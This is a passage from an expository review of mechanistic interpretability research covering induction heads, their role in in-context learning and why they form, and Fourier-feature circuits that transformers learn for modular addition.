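q_i = W_Q x_i, k_j = W_K x_j, v_j = W_V x_j

The score for attending from position i to position j is the dot product q_i · k_j, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head turns its scores into proportions,

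a_ij = e^(q_i · k_j) / Σ e^(q_i · k_m), summed over all positions m up to i,

and adds W_O Σ a_ij v_j to the residual stream at position i. W_Q and W_K therefore determine where the head attends, and W_V and W_O determine what it writes.

Suppose a two-layer model is given "A B C A" and must predict the next token. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and writes a record of the token there. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, A, with these records. The table assumes that a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0.

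| Position | Token | Record from the first layer | Score from position 4 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | "Follows A" | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | C | "Follows B" | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | "Follows C" | 0 | 0.7% |

The head then copies information about B to position 4, which raises B's logit, the number from which the model computes B's probability. In longer texts, the match needs a higher score to receive the same share of attention. With one match among 1,000 tokens, a score of 5 would give B only 13 percent of the attention, and a score of about 11 would give it 98 percent.

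The first head affects the second through the second head's keys. Let e_j be the vector of the token at position j, and let P be the product W_O W_V for the previous-token head. After the first layer, the stream at position j contains e_j + P e_(j−1), so the induction head's score includes the term

(W_Q e_i) · (W_K P e_(j−1)).

Training has to make this term large when the current token matches the token before position j. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition. A standard one-layer model cannot use it, because its key at B's position contains no information about what came before B. It can only copy earlier tokens that often follow the current one in text generally.

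Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which the statistics of ordinary language don't help predict. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. They also multiplied out the matrices for matching and copying and examined their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, which both matching and copying require. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but both matrices in the induction heads were strongly biased towards positive ones.

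### Wiring, attention pattern and behaviour

Researchers use "induction head" to mean the wiring just described, the attention pattern it produces, or the behaviour of completing "A B … A" with B, each of which can occur without the others.

Different connections between heads can produce the same pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, 1. The later head shifts this by one and attends to position 2, where B is. The earlier head feeds the later head's query instead of its key, and nothing at B's position needs to record that B followed A.

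To measure the pattern, researchers usually repeat a sequence of N tokens and average the attention that each token in the second copy pays to the token after its first occurrence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula

I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i = N + 1 to 2N − 1.

This score does not measure what the head writes. Olsson and colleagues therefore also required an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had the attention pattern but lowered that logit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a measure of matching alone was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction.

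The behaviour doesn't require attention. *Mamba* (2023) calls a task "induction heads", and the model it introduces for that task has no attention heads.

### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th.

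In models with more than one layer, this drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, a drop of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability at the 500th token. Induction heads formed in the same period, but the two changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that models may at this point learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

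They therefore intervened in two ways. They first changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the current and previous positions' keys:

k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1), where s is a learned number between 0 and 1.

This lets a single layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training. The second intervention was ablation, disabling a component to see what changes. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the measured in-context learning depended on induction heads. Ablating the heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads account for most of it.

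They had no ablations for the full-scale models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models rested on correlation and on the resemblance to small models. Examples from the 13-billion-parameter model made the claim more plausible. Heads that copied random sequences also attended to the corresponding word in a translation, or to earlier examples of the right category in a labelling task. These examples show that the heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

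### Copying text and learning a task

In-context learning often means, more narrowly, learning a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that carry a summary of such a task. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

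Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 percent of heads by function-vector score and the top 2 percent by induction score overlapped little, and in seven models not at all. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores were correlated. Ablating induction heads could therefore also disable heads that carry task summaries.

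To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way reduced accuracy on few-example tasks about as little as ablating random heads did, while ablating function-vector heads reduced it substantially. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

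Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues thus comes from measuring two different abilities. The result shows that heads that do only induction contribute little to learning tasks in the larger models. Matching and copying may still be useful for these tasks, because the ablation spared any head that ranked highly on both measures.

Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea by training a billion-parameter model with much less incentive to copy. They excluded from the loss the 31.7 percent of training tokens that the model could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens. The resulting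 model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than that of a normally trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever gave more than 80 percent of its attention to the matching position, compared with 12 in the normally trained model.

The modified model still learned tasks like naming capitals at about the same point in training as the normal model. Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5 percent, against 20.6 percent for the normal model. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the right answer, so copying one was always wrong, the modified model did better, at 22.1 percent against 15.1. When Şahin and colleagues measured the drop in loss only at positions where copying could not help, the normal model's sudden jump disappeared. Learning these tasks therefore does not require many strong induction heads to form suddenly. A small amount of induction may still be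 necessary, because some copying survived in the modified model and the main comparison used one seed.

Copying itself remains important, since it could predict nearly a third of the tokens in that training text. Ablating induction heads has a large effect when the task is to predict sequences of arbitrary tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired one with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

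### Evidence from 2026

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on three models of equal depth: a standard 3-billion-parameter transformer, one that started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers during training, and one that applied a single block of layers twice. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt performance on few-example tasks more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads caused the larger drop in improvement between early and late tokens.

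Kapl and colleagues found that the relative importance of the two kinds of head depended on how they had built the model. When they ablated 9 percent of heads, function-vector heads mattered more for predicting later tokens in the standard model, whereas induction heads eventually mattered more in the other two. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original shallow network. The number of induction heads in that model therefore partly reflects copying by its designers, much as gene duplication can multiply regulatory links.

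Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found that induction heads in the early layers of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more abstract features. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query and key matched on the vowel sound, but it still copied as a literal induction head would, promoting another line break. This analysis traces contributions on individual examples, so it explains how the head works but doesn't measure how much the model depends on it.

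Attention heads are only part of the circuit. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in small open models and, separately, the MLP in the same layer. In the smallest model, disabling the MLP lowered a copying score by 2.16, while disabling the head lowered it by 1.41.

### The same job without attention

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. State-space models such as Mamba instead compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state that they update at each token. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of several designs on associative recall. For example, the right answer after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3.

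To locate the association between C and 3, they changed the first C, which removed the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original activity at a single position, just before the second layer. If restoring it at the 3 brings back the answer, the first layer has recorded there that 3 follows C, as in an induction circuit. If restoring it at the final C brings back the answer, the first layer has already retrieved it. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the widest networks. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention.

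| Network | Intact | First C changed | Restored at the 3 | Restored at the final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Mamba does the whole task in one layer, but Arora and colleagues found two steps inside that layer. A short convolution first blends each token with the few before it, and the state then handles retrieval. Mamba failed when the convolution covered only the current token and succeeded when it covered the previous one too. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a minimal circuit in which the convolution pairs each token with its predecessor, the state stores the pairs, and a query retrieves the second token of the pair whose first token matches. The circuit also varies within Mamba. On a harder task, where associated tokens need not be neighbours, Mamba networks without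 the convolution learned a two-layer method like the transformer's.

Whether these circuits belong to one functional kind depends on how one describes their job. If the job is completing "A B … A" with B, they all belong, but so would any other method that gives the right answer. A narrower, more informative kind would include only networks that record which token each token followed, match the current token against those records and output the token whose record matches. The standard transformer circuit and Mamba's both qualify, although different components make the record. GPT-2's second mechanism does not, because it finds B by its position. In a circuit of the narrower kind, changing the record at B from "follows A" to "follows D" should make the network predict B after D.

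Circuits of the same class can differ in how well they work. With 32 pairs to remember, transformers reached 100 percent accuracy once their vectors had 32 entries, while Mamba rose from 74 percent at that size to 90 percent with 256 entries. Mamba has to fit more associations into a fixed-size state as the text grows, whereas a transformer keeps every key.

Hybrid models combine both kinds of layer and can divide the job between them. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled attention in three hybrids and retrieval fell to zero. They concluded that retrieval depends only on attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for newer hybrids, including Qwen3.5. Removing only the earliest linear-attention layer, which also compresses the past into a fixed-size state, cut retrieval accuracy to 5 percent or less, even though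 all the standard attention layers were intact. Transplanting that layer's state from another run changed which item the model retrieved. In these models, standard attention retrieves the item, but the earlier layer helps determine what it looks for.

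## Why induction heads form

Networks with quite different designs learn to complete "A B … A" with B, so the reason is probably something they share. It could be the task, if few other solutions predict equally well. It could be the training text, if repetition makes copying useful, or gradient descent, if it reaches this solution more easily than others.

### The best prediction for a random Markov chain

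In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) chose a task for which they could calculate the best prediction. They generated each training sequence from a new Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The chains usually had two or three possible tokens. Because the probabilities change with every sequence, a network can't memorize them and has to estimate them from the sequence so far.

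Suppose that only B and C can follow A, and that so far B has followed it three times and C once. The raw counts give B a probability of 3/4, but four observations are too few to trust completely. If every value of B's probability p was equally likely at the outset, the best prediction is the average of p, weighted by how well each value accounts for the counts:

∫ p · p³(1 − p) dp / ∫ p³(1 − p) dp = (1/30) / (1/20) = 2/3, with p running from 0 to 1.

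The general formula is (c + 1)/(N + k), where c is how often a given token has followed the current one, N is the number of successors observed so far, and k is the number of possible successors. In the example, this is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2).

An induction head can come close to this. If it attends equally to every token whose record matches A, it spreads its attention over three Bs and one C, and its output is three parts B to one part C. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. Averaging discards the number of observations, which the formula uses. After 30 Bs and 10 Cs, the best prediction would be 31/42, or 0.74, instead of 2/3. Still, when 2/3 is the best prediction, predicting 3/4 raises the expected loss by only 0.017, while ignoring the counts and predicting 1/2 raises it by 0.057.

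Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs. These models ended close to the lowest achievable loss, and their attention matched the standard induction circuit. One-layer transformers never reached this solution.

However, different architectures can learn different circuits for the same task. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba networks on the same kind of data. A one-layer Mamba matched the formula more closely than a two-layer transformer did. As in the recall task that Arora and colleagues studied, Mamba relied on its short convolution, which had to cover at least r + 1 tokens if the next token depended on the last r. The task explains why both designs learn to count what followed the current token, but how they do it depends on the architecture.

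### What a one-layer transformer cannot do cheaply

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer must be far larger than a two-layer one to do exact copying. They measure size as the product of the number of heads h, the vector length m and the number of bits of precision p. For one layer, this product must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n. For two layers, h and m can stay constant while p grows with the logarithm of n.

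The proof turns the network into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them but can't tell her which. Since Alice's message has to work for any choice, it must contain at least k bits. Suppose that her list is 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit. They write the sequence

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

Alice's bits are at positions 2, 4 and 6. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a zero before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. A network that does the induction task must output the token that followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

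In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the whole sequence. Alice can add up the contributions of her tokens without knowing where Bob's question mark is, and send him the totals. The totals take a number of bits proportional to hmp, so hmp must be at least proportional to k, and therefore to n. This argument fails for two layers because the first layer can combine each of Alice's bits with the token before it.

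The theorem rules out a small one-layer solution for very long sequences, but it is too weak to explain why one-layer models fail on short ones. A layer with 8 heads, vectors of 64 entries and 16 bits of precision has a size of 8,192, and the theorem doesn't rule out a layer of this size for sequences of 16,000 tokens. The better explanation for ordinary models is still that a single layer's keys contain no information about the preceding token. Sanford and colleagues also don't prove which two-layer circuit a network will use, or whether training will produce one.

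That second gap matters in practice. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads for chains in which the next token depends on any fixed number of earlier tokens. When Edelman and colleagues made the next token depend on the last two tokens, networks with three heads per layer came close to the lowest possible loss, but networks with one head per layer did no better than if they had used only the last token.

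### What the training text has to contain

Ordinary text is not a series of random Markov chains, and a model can predict much of it without copying. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, therefore studied when the heads form on web text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per training update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before induction heads began to form was approximately

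U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, it predicts about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore reduce the number of updates needed but increase the number of tokens.

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The correlation between the predicted and observed number of tokens was 0.986, partly because both numbers rise with batch size and context size regardless of when the heads form. The number of updates fell with every increase in batch size or context size, which is more informative than the correlation. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six configurations with three seeds each, and the heads in each configuration formed at nearly the same point across seeds.

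With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. Short contexts contain few repeated word pairs, so the researchers generated artificial text in which they could control the repetition. They varied two quantities:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, where some other token B followed A the first time.
- **Reliability** is the probability that B follows again.

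They trained 60 models on different combinations and fitted a boundary above which the heads form:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The boundary lies at a reliability of about 37 percent when the frequency is 10 percent, and about 89 percent when the frequency is 1 percent. The curve is only approximate, since at a frequency of 10 percent the heads formed at a reliability of 30 percent, which is below the boundary.

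Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 10 percent and the reliability 90 percent, but not when the two values were swapped. Completed repetitions make up 9 percent of all tokens in both data sets, but in the swapped one, a head that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Repetition alone was not enough either. When the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before, no head developed the usual attention pattern, even with frequency and reliability both at 90 percent, although other measures showed partial induction in some of these models. Natural language also has a few very common words, as well as groups of words that behave alike, but these two properties made a difference only near the boundary.

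*Mechanistic Data Attribution* found evidence against one possible reading of these results, that a burst of repetitive text sets off the sudden formation of induction heads. The training examples that contributed most to induction were spread evenly over training. Examples from before or after the transition promoted the heads as effectively as examples from the transition itself, and masking 95 percent of the examples from that period did not stop the heads from developing. The data seem to act cumulatively, so the sudden formation of the heads needs another explanation.

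### The order in which the parts form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed how gradient descent builds the circuit in a simplified two-layer transformer. The network receives N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and must output that item's label. It has 28D² weights, where D is the length of each item's vector, or about 115,000 for D = 64.

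They proved that training can be described with 19 numbers, whatever the size of the network. The proof relies on symmetry. If rotating all the items, labels or position vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, it must leave the average gradient unchanged too. Only a few simple weight matrices have this property, and 19 numbers are enough to specify them. A network that starts with all its weights at zero therefore never leaves this 19-dimensional space.

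Three of the 19 numbers grew large in experiments, and together they make up an induction head. The first, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, β, makes the final item attend to the label whose record matches. The third, γ, makes the network output the second layer's result. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the rest at zero, the head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

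They then proved that the three always emerge in the reverse of the order in which the network uses them:

1. γ comes first. Before any attention has formed, the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up a small part of this average, proportional to 1/N, so outputting the average helps a little.
2. β comes next. The untrained first layer also returns an average, so each label's record contains only a faint trace of its item. The benefit of matching is proportional to 1/N × 1/N.
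3. α comes last. Once the network can match records and output the result, clearer records bring a large benefit, and α grows quickly.

The slow second step makes the total time grow with N², so doubling the number of pairs in the context quadruples it. This result assumes that only the three numbers can change, that all the vectors are at right angles to one another, and that the question is always about the last pair. Starting from zero is a more important limitation here, because a proof about one starting point can't show that different starting points lead to the same circuit. In the same study, however, a standard two-layer transformer trained from random weights ended with the same dominant structure plus some noise.

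In the Markov-chain task, networks also learn a simpler solution first. For a long time they predict the next token from how common each token is, ignoring the current one. After "A B A B A B A", this method favours A, which makes up four of the seven tokens, even though B has followed A every time. To test whether this stage helps, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains in which single-token frequencies carry no information. These networks learned the pair statistics much faster, even when tested on the original chains, so the simpler solution seems to delay the better one.

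Their analysis also predicted that, on the way to the solution, the first layer would come to favour tokens an odd number of steps back, such as three or five. The same pattern appeared in real transformers shortly before the induction head formed. It is a by-product of the path training takes, since only the token one step back is useful for the task.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar replacement in another task. Early in training, first-layer heads reduced the loss by writing directly to the output. By the end, removing this direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating part of the final model shows only what the model relies on at that stage, not how it developed the ability.

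### Context length has no single effect

The N² rule does not hold for every task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) derived a much weaker dependence for Markov chains with ten possible tokens, where the time to formation grows as N/log N with sequence length N. The table compares how the number of updates changes when the context doubles.

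| Study | Training data | Updates needed after doubling the context |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Item–label pairs, one of which matches | 4 times as many |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, predicting only the last token | About 1.8 times as many (from 256 to 512 tokens) |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Web text | About 0.65 times as many |

The difference probably comes from what a longer context adds in each case. In the first task, it adds wrong labels but never a second match. In a chain with ten tokens, the current token recurs throughout the sequence, so the number of matches grows with the context. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that in web text, a longer context gives each update more tokens and more repeated pairs to learn from, which outweighs the harder search. The three results are therefore compatible, but none is a general law about induction heads.

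Gibson and colleagues also explain why networks in their task can leave the single-token stage without relying on chance. Two weak correlations push the weights towards the induction head from the start. In a random chain, the next token is slightly more likely than average to repeat the previous one, which pushes the first layer slightly towards attending one step back. The other correlation pushes the second layer towards matching. When the researchers removed the first correlation, attention to the previous token grew more slowly at first, as their theory predicted.

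### Why the first layer can change suddenly

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied only the first half of the circuit, the head that copies the previous token. They asked which attention pattern is most probable given a preference for small weights and a certain number of training sequences. The two competing patterns are attending equally to all tokens, which needs no special weights, and attending only to the previous token, which needs large weights but fits the data better. The benefit of a better fit grows with the amount of data, while the penalty for large weights stays fixed.

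With standard attention, each of the two patterns is better than any similar pattern, and intermediate patterns are worse than both. The most probable pattern therefore switches abruptly from one to the other at a critical amount of data, about 300 sequences in the main experiment. With linear attention, which omits the exponential step that turns scores into proportions, the copying pattern develops gradually.

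This explanation is based on optimality under an explicit penalty, and Lavie and colleagues treat whether training reaches the optimum as a separate question. In their experiments, networks with standard attention always reached the optimum. Some with linear attention got stuck in worse solutions, and the researchers left those runs out of their comparison. The jump occurs across training runs with increasing amounts of data, so it doesn't directly explain a sudden change within a single run.

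### When a network memorizes instead

Edelman and colleagues generated a new chain for every sequence. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this amounts to unlimited data. Gibson and colleagues instead trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on a fixed set of K chains, so the network could also memorize all K chains, infer which one generated the context, and look up its probabilities.

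Memorizing gives a lower training loss than an induction head, because recognizing one of a few known chains takes less evidence than estimating 100 probabilities from scratch. But it fails on chains outside the training set. Which solution a network ended up with depended on K:

| Number of training chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizes and never forms an induction head |
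| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms an induction head, then abandons it for memorization if training lasts long enough |
| Above about 7,000 | Forms an induction head and keeps it |

The lower threshold depends on whether the induction head or memorization develops faster. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, K, while memorization takes longer as K increases. Whichever circuit first predicts better receives more of the training signal, which holds back the other. Gibson and colleagues tested this by slowing the growth of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. At 94 chains, the outcome depended on the seed: some of the 64 networks formed an induction head quickly, and others had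 not formed one after 50,000 updates.

The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains a network of a given size can store. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long networks took to memorize, and a second method gave about 5,000.

The memorizing circuit can also generalize. Its second layer averages information about all neighbouring pairs in the context, and an MLP turns this summary into a prediction. A simplified network of this kind, without an induction head, came close to the best prediction for new chains when it had enough training chains and a summary long enough to hold all the transition probabilities. Generalizing on this task therefore does not require an induction head, although an induction head is the easier solution to reach in a small network with standard attention.

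### Whether this is an equilibrium explanation

The three explanations mostly concern different questions. The task explains why a network should use the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and the limits of the architecture explain why a transformer needs two layers to do this efficiently. The data explain whether copying is worth learning. Training dynamics explain which available solution the network learns first, and how soon.

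They do conflict for networks trained on between 94 and 7,000 chains. If training always led to the solution with the lowest loss, these networks would memorize from the beginning. Instead, they form an induction head first because it is quicker to learn. A researcher who stopped training early would find a circuit that is neither optimal for the training data nor permanent. The explanation has to include the training history here, because the circuit found depends on how long training lasted.

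The case for an equilibrium is stronger for ordinary language models, if the feature to be explained is the ability to copy. Induction formed in models of many sizes, and at nearly the same point in training with different seeds. It also recovers from disturbance. When Kapl and colleagues added layers to a model during training, its induction scores fell and then quickly rose again, although this is a mild test because the new layers were copies of old ones. The feature also changes with the incentive. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little reward for copying had far fewer strong induction heads.

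But this explanation doesn't account for which heads do induction. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters each. Induction appeared early, after about 6 billion tokens in one model and 10 billion in another, but the heads responsible changed substantially over the rest of training. Some of the dominant heads lost the induction pattern completely. So explaining why a particular head does induction in the finished model requires the model's training history, even if almost any training run would have produced some induction head.

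The equilibrium also depends on a transformer with at least two layers, contexts of more than 16 tokens, reliable repetition, and text too varied to memorize. The last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can count the "chains" in a body of text. New names and arbitrary strings keep appearing, so copying should stay useful however long training lasts. Researchers could test whether the incentive to copy maintains induction heads by continuing to train a finished model on text in which repeated pairs are no longer reliable. If it does, the heads should fade. If they persist, their presence in a model would partly reflect what was useful earlier in training.

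## Modular addition, where the best solution can be derived

Researchers can write down the best possible solution to modular addition and list every possible input, but nobody can do either for predicting ordinary text. In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. A clock adds hours this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it shows 1 o'clock.

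For p = 113 there are only 113², or 12,769, possible questions, so researchers can check a network on all of them. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, so it has to learn all the arithmetic in training. It is also small enough for researchers to read the solution from the weights.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 113. The network had memorized these pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it needed about 10,000 to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call such delayed generalization grokking. The finished circuit works in four steps:

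1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and b becomes a similar pair. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two positions into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
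3. For every possible answer c, the output weights turn these into the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

Take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. Each number is about 51 degrees further round the circle than the one before, so 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. The angles add up to 463 degrees, or 103 after a full turn, which is where 2 lies. The scores are:

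| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With p = 113, the right answer still scores 1, but the nearest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, so the gap is only about 0.0015. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as one of these wrong answers, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. That would take large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

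Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers score closest to the right one. At k = 14, these are the answers 8 away from the right one, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn. At k = 35 the same answers score −0.99, so adding the scores from the two frequencies removes the ambiguity. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.6.

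Ablations confirmed that the network uses this circuit to compute its answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. Training with four more seeds produced the same algorithm with other frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another.

### Why the best network uses waves

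Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, gave an optimality explanation for these waves. They studied a simpler network, with one hidden layer and units that square their input. Its output for answer c is

f(c) = Σ (u_i(a) + v_i(b))² w_i(c),

where the sum runs over the units, and u_i, v_i and w_i are unit i's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. The margin for one pair is the right answer's output minus the highest wrong one, and the network's margin is the smallest margin over all pairs. Since larger weights would increase any positive margin, the comparison has to hold the size of the network fixed. Morwani and colleagues measured size by

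(Σ s_i³)^(1/3),

where s_i is the square root of the sum of unit i's squared weights.

They proved that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) units and the data include all p² pairs, the largest possible margin at size 1 is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

In any network that reaches it, the three sets of weights of each active unit are cosine waves of one shared frequency, and the phase of the output wave is the sum of the phases of the input waves. Each of the (p − 1)/2 different frequencies appears in at least one unit. The proof has four main steps:

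1. **Replace the worst case with an average.** The average margin over all pairs and all wrong answers is never smaller than the network's margin. It is also easier to handle, because it is a sum of separate contributions from the units.
2. **Write the weights as sums of waves.** The terms u² and v² average out because each depends on only one of the two numbers. What remains of a unit's contribution is proportional to Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), where û(j) is the amount of frequency j in u, and likewise for v and w.
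3. **Find the best unit.** A product of three amounts rewards concentration. If a unit has an amount 1 of a single frequency in each set of weights, the product is 1. If it splits its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each amount falls to 0.71, and the sum is 2 × 0.71³, or only 0.71.
4. **Combine the best units.** Some combination gives every pair the same margin and every wrong answer the same score. The average then equals the worst case, so no network can do better.

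Every frequency must appear because the wrong answers must tie. When p = 7, the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 give each wrong answer the scores 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90 in some order, so its total is always −0.5. Leaving out a frequency would make the totals unequal.

This last result depends on how size is measured. Doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies its output by eight, so one unit of size 1 has the same total output as eight units of size 1/2. The measure that adds up cubes counts them as equally large. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares, so it penalizes the eight small units twice as much as the single large one, which favors using fewer units in this kind of network. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary weight decay would lead the network to use all the frequencies.

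Colin Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that, as the penalty on weight size shrinks towards zero, the margin of the network with the lowest penalized loss approaches the largest possible margin. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent reaches that lowest loss. In experiments with the matching penalty, however, gradient descent did approach the predicted margin, and the trained networks used every frequency. When Morwani and colleagues used ordinary weight decay and standard units, which pass on their summed input only when it is positive, a single frequency typically accounted for about 90 percent of a unit's input weights, measured by squared amplitude.

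They also constructed a network of the same design that fits all the data without concentrating on particular frequencies. The task alone therefore can't fully explain the waves, because it allows other solutions, which the preference for a large margin rules out.

### How each unit settles on a frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how training produces the waves. They trained a network with 512 standard units on all pairs of inputs for p = 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Each unit began with a random mixture of frequencies and ended with only one, and all 11 appeared in the trained network.

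The theory covers the early part of training for squaring units with small starting weights. Within each unit, the frequencies initially grow independently. A frequency grows faster if more of it is present at the start and if its input and output phases are already close to the relation that the best solution requires. Because growth is nearly exponential, a small lead becomes a large one, and a single frequency comes to dominate the unit.

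Chance therefore determines each unit's frequency but has little effect on a wide network as a whole. If each unit settled on one of the 11 frequencies independently and with equal probability, 512 units would almost certainly cover all of them, while 20 units would typically miss one or two.

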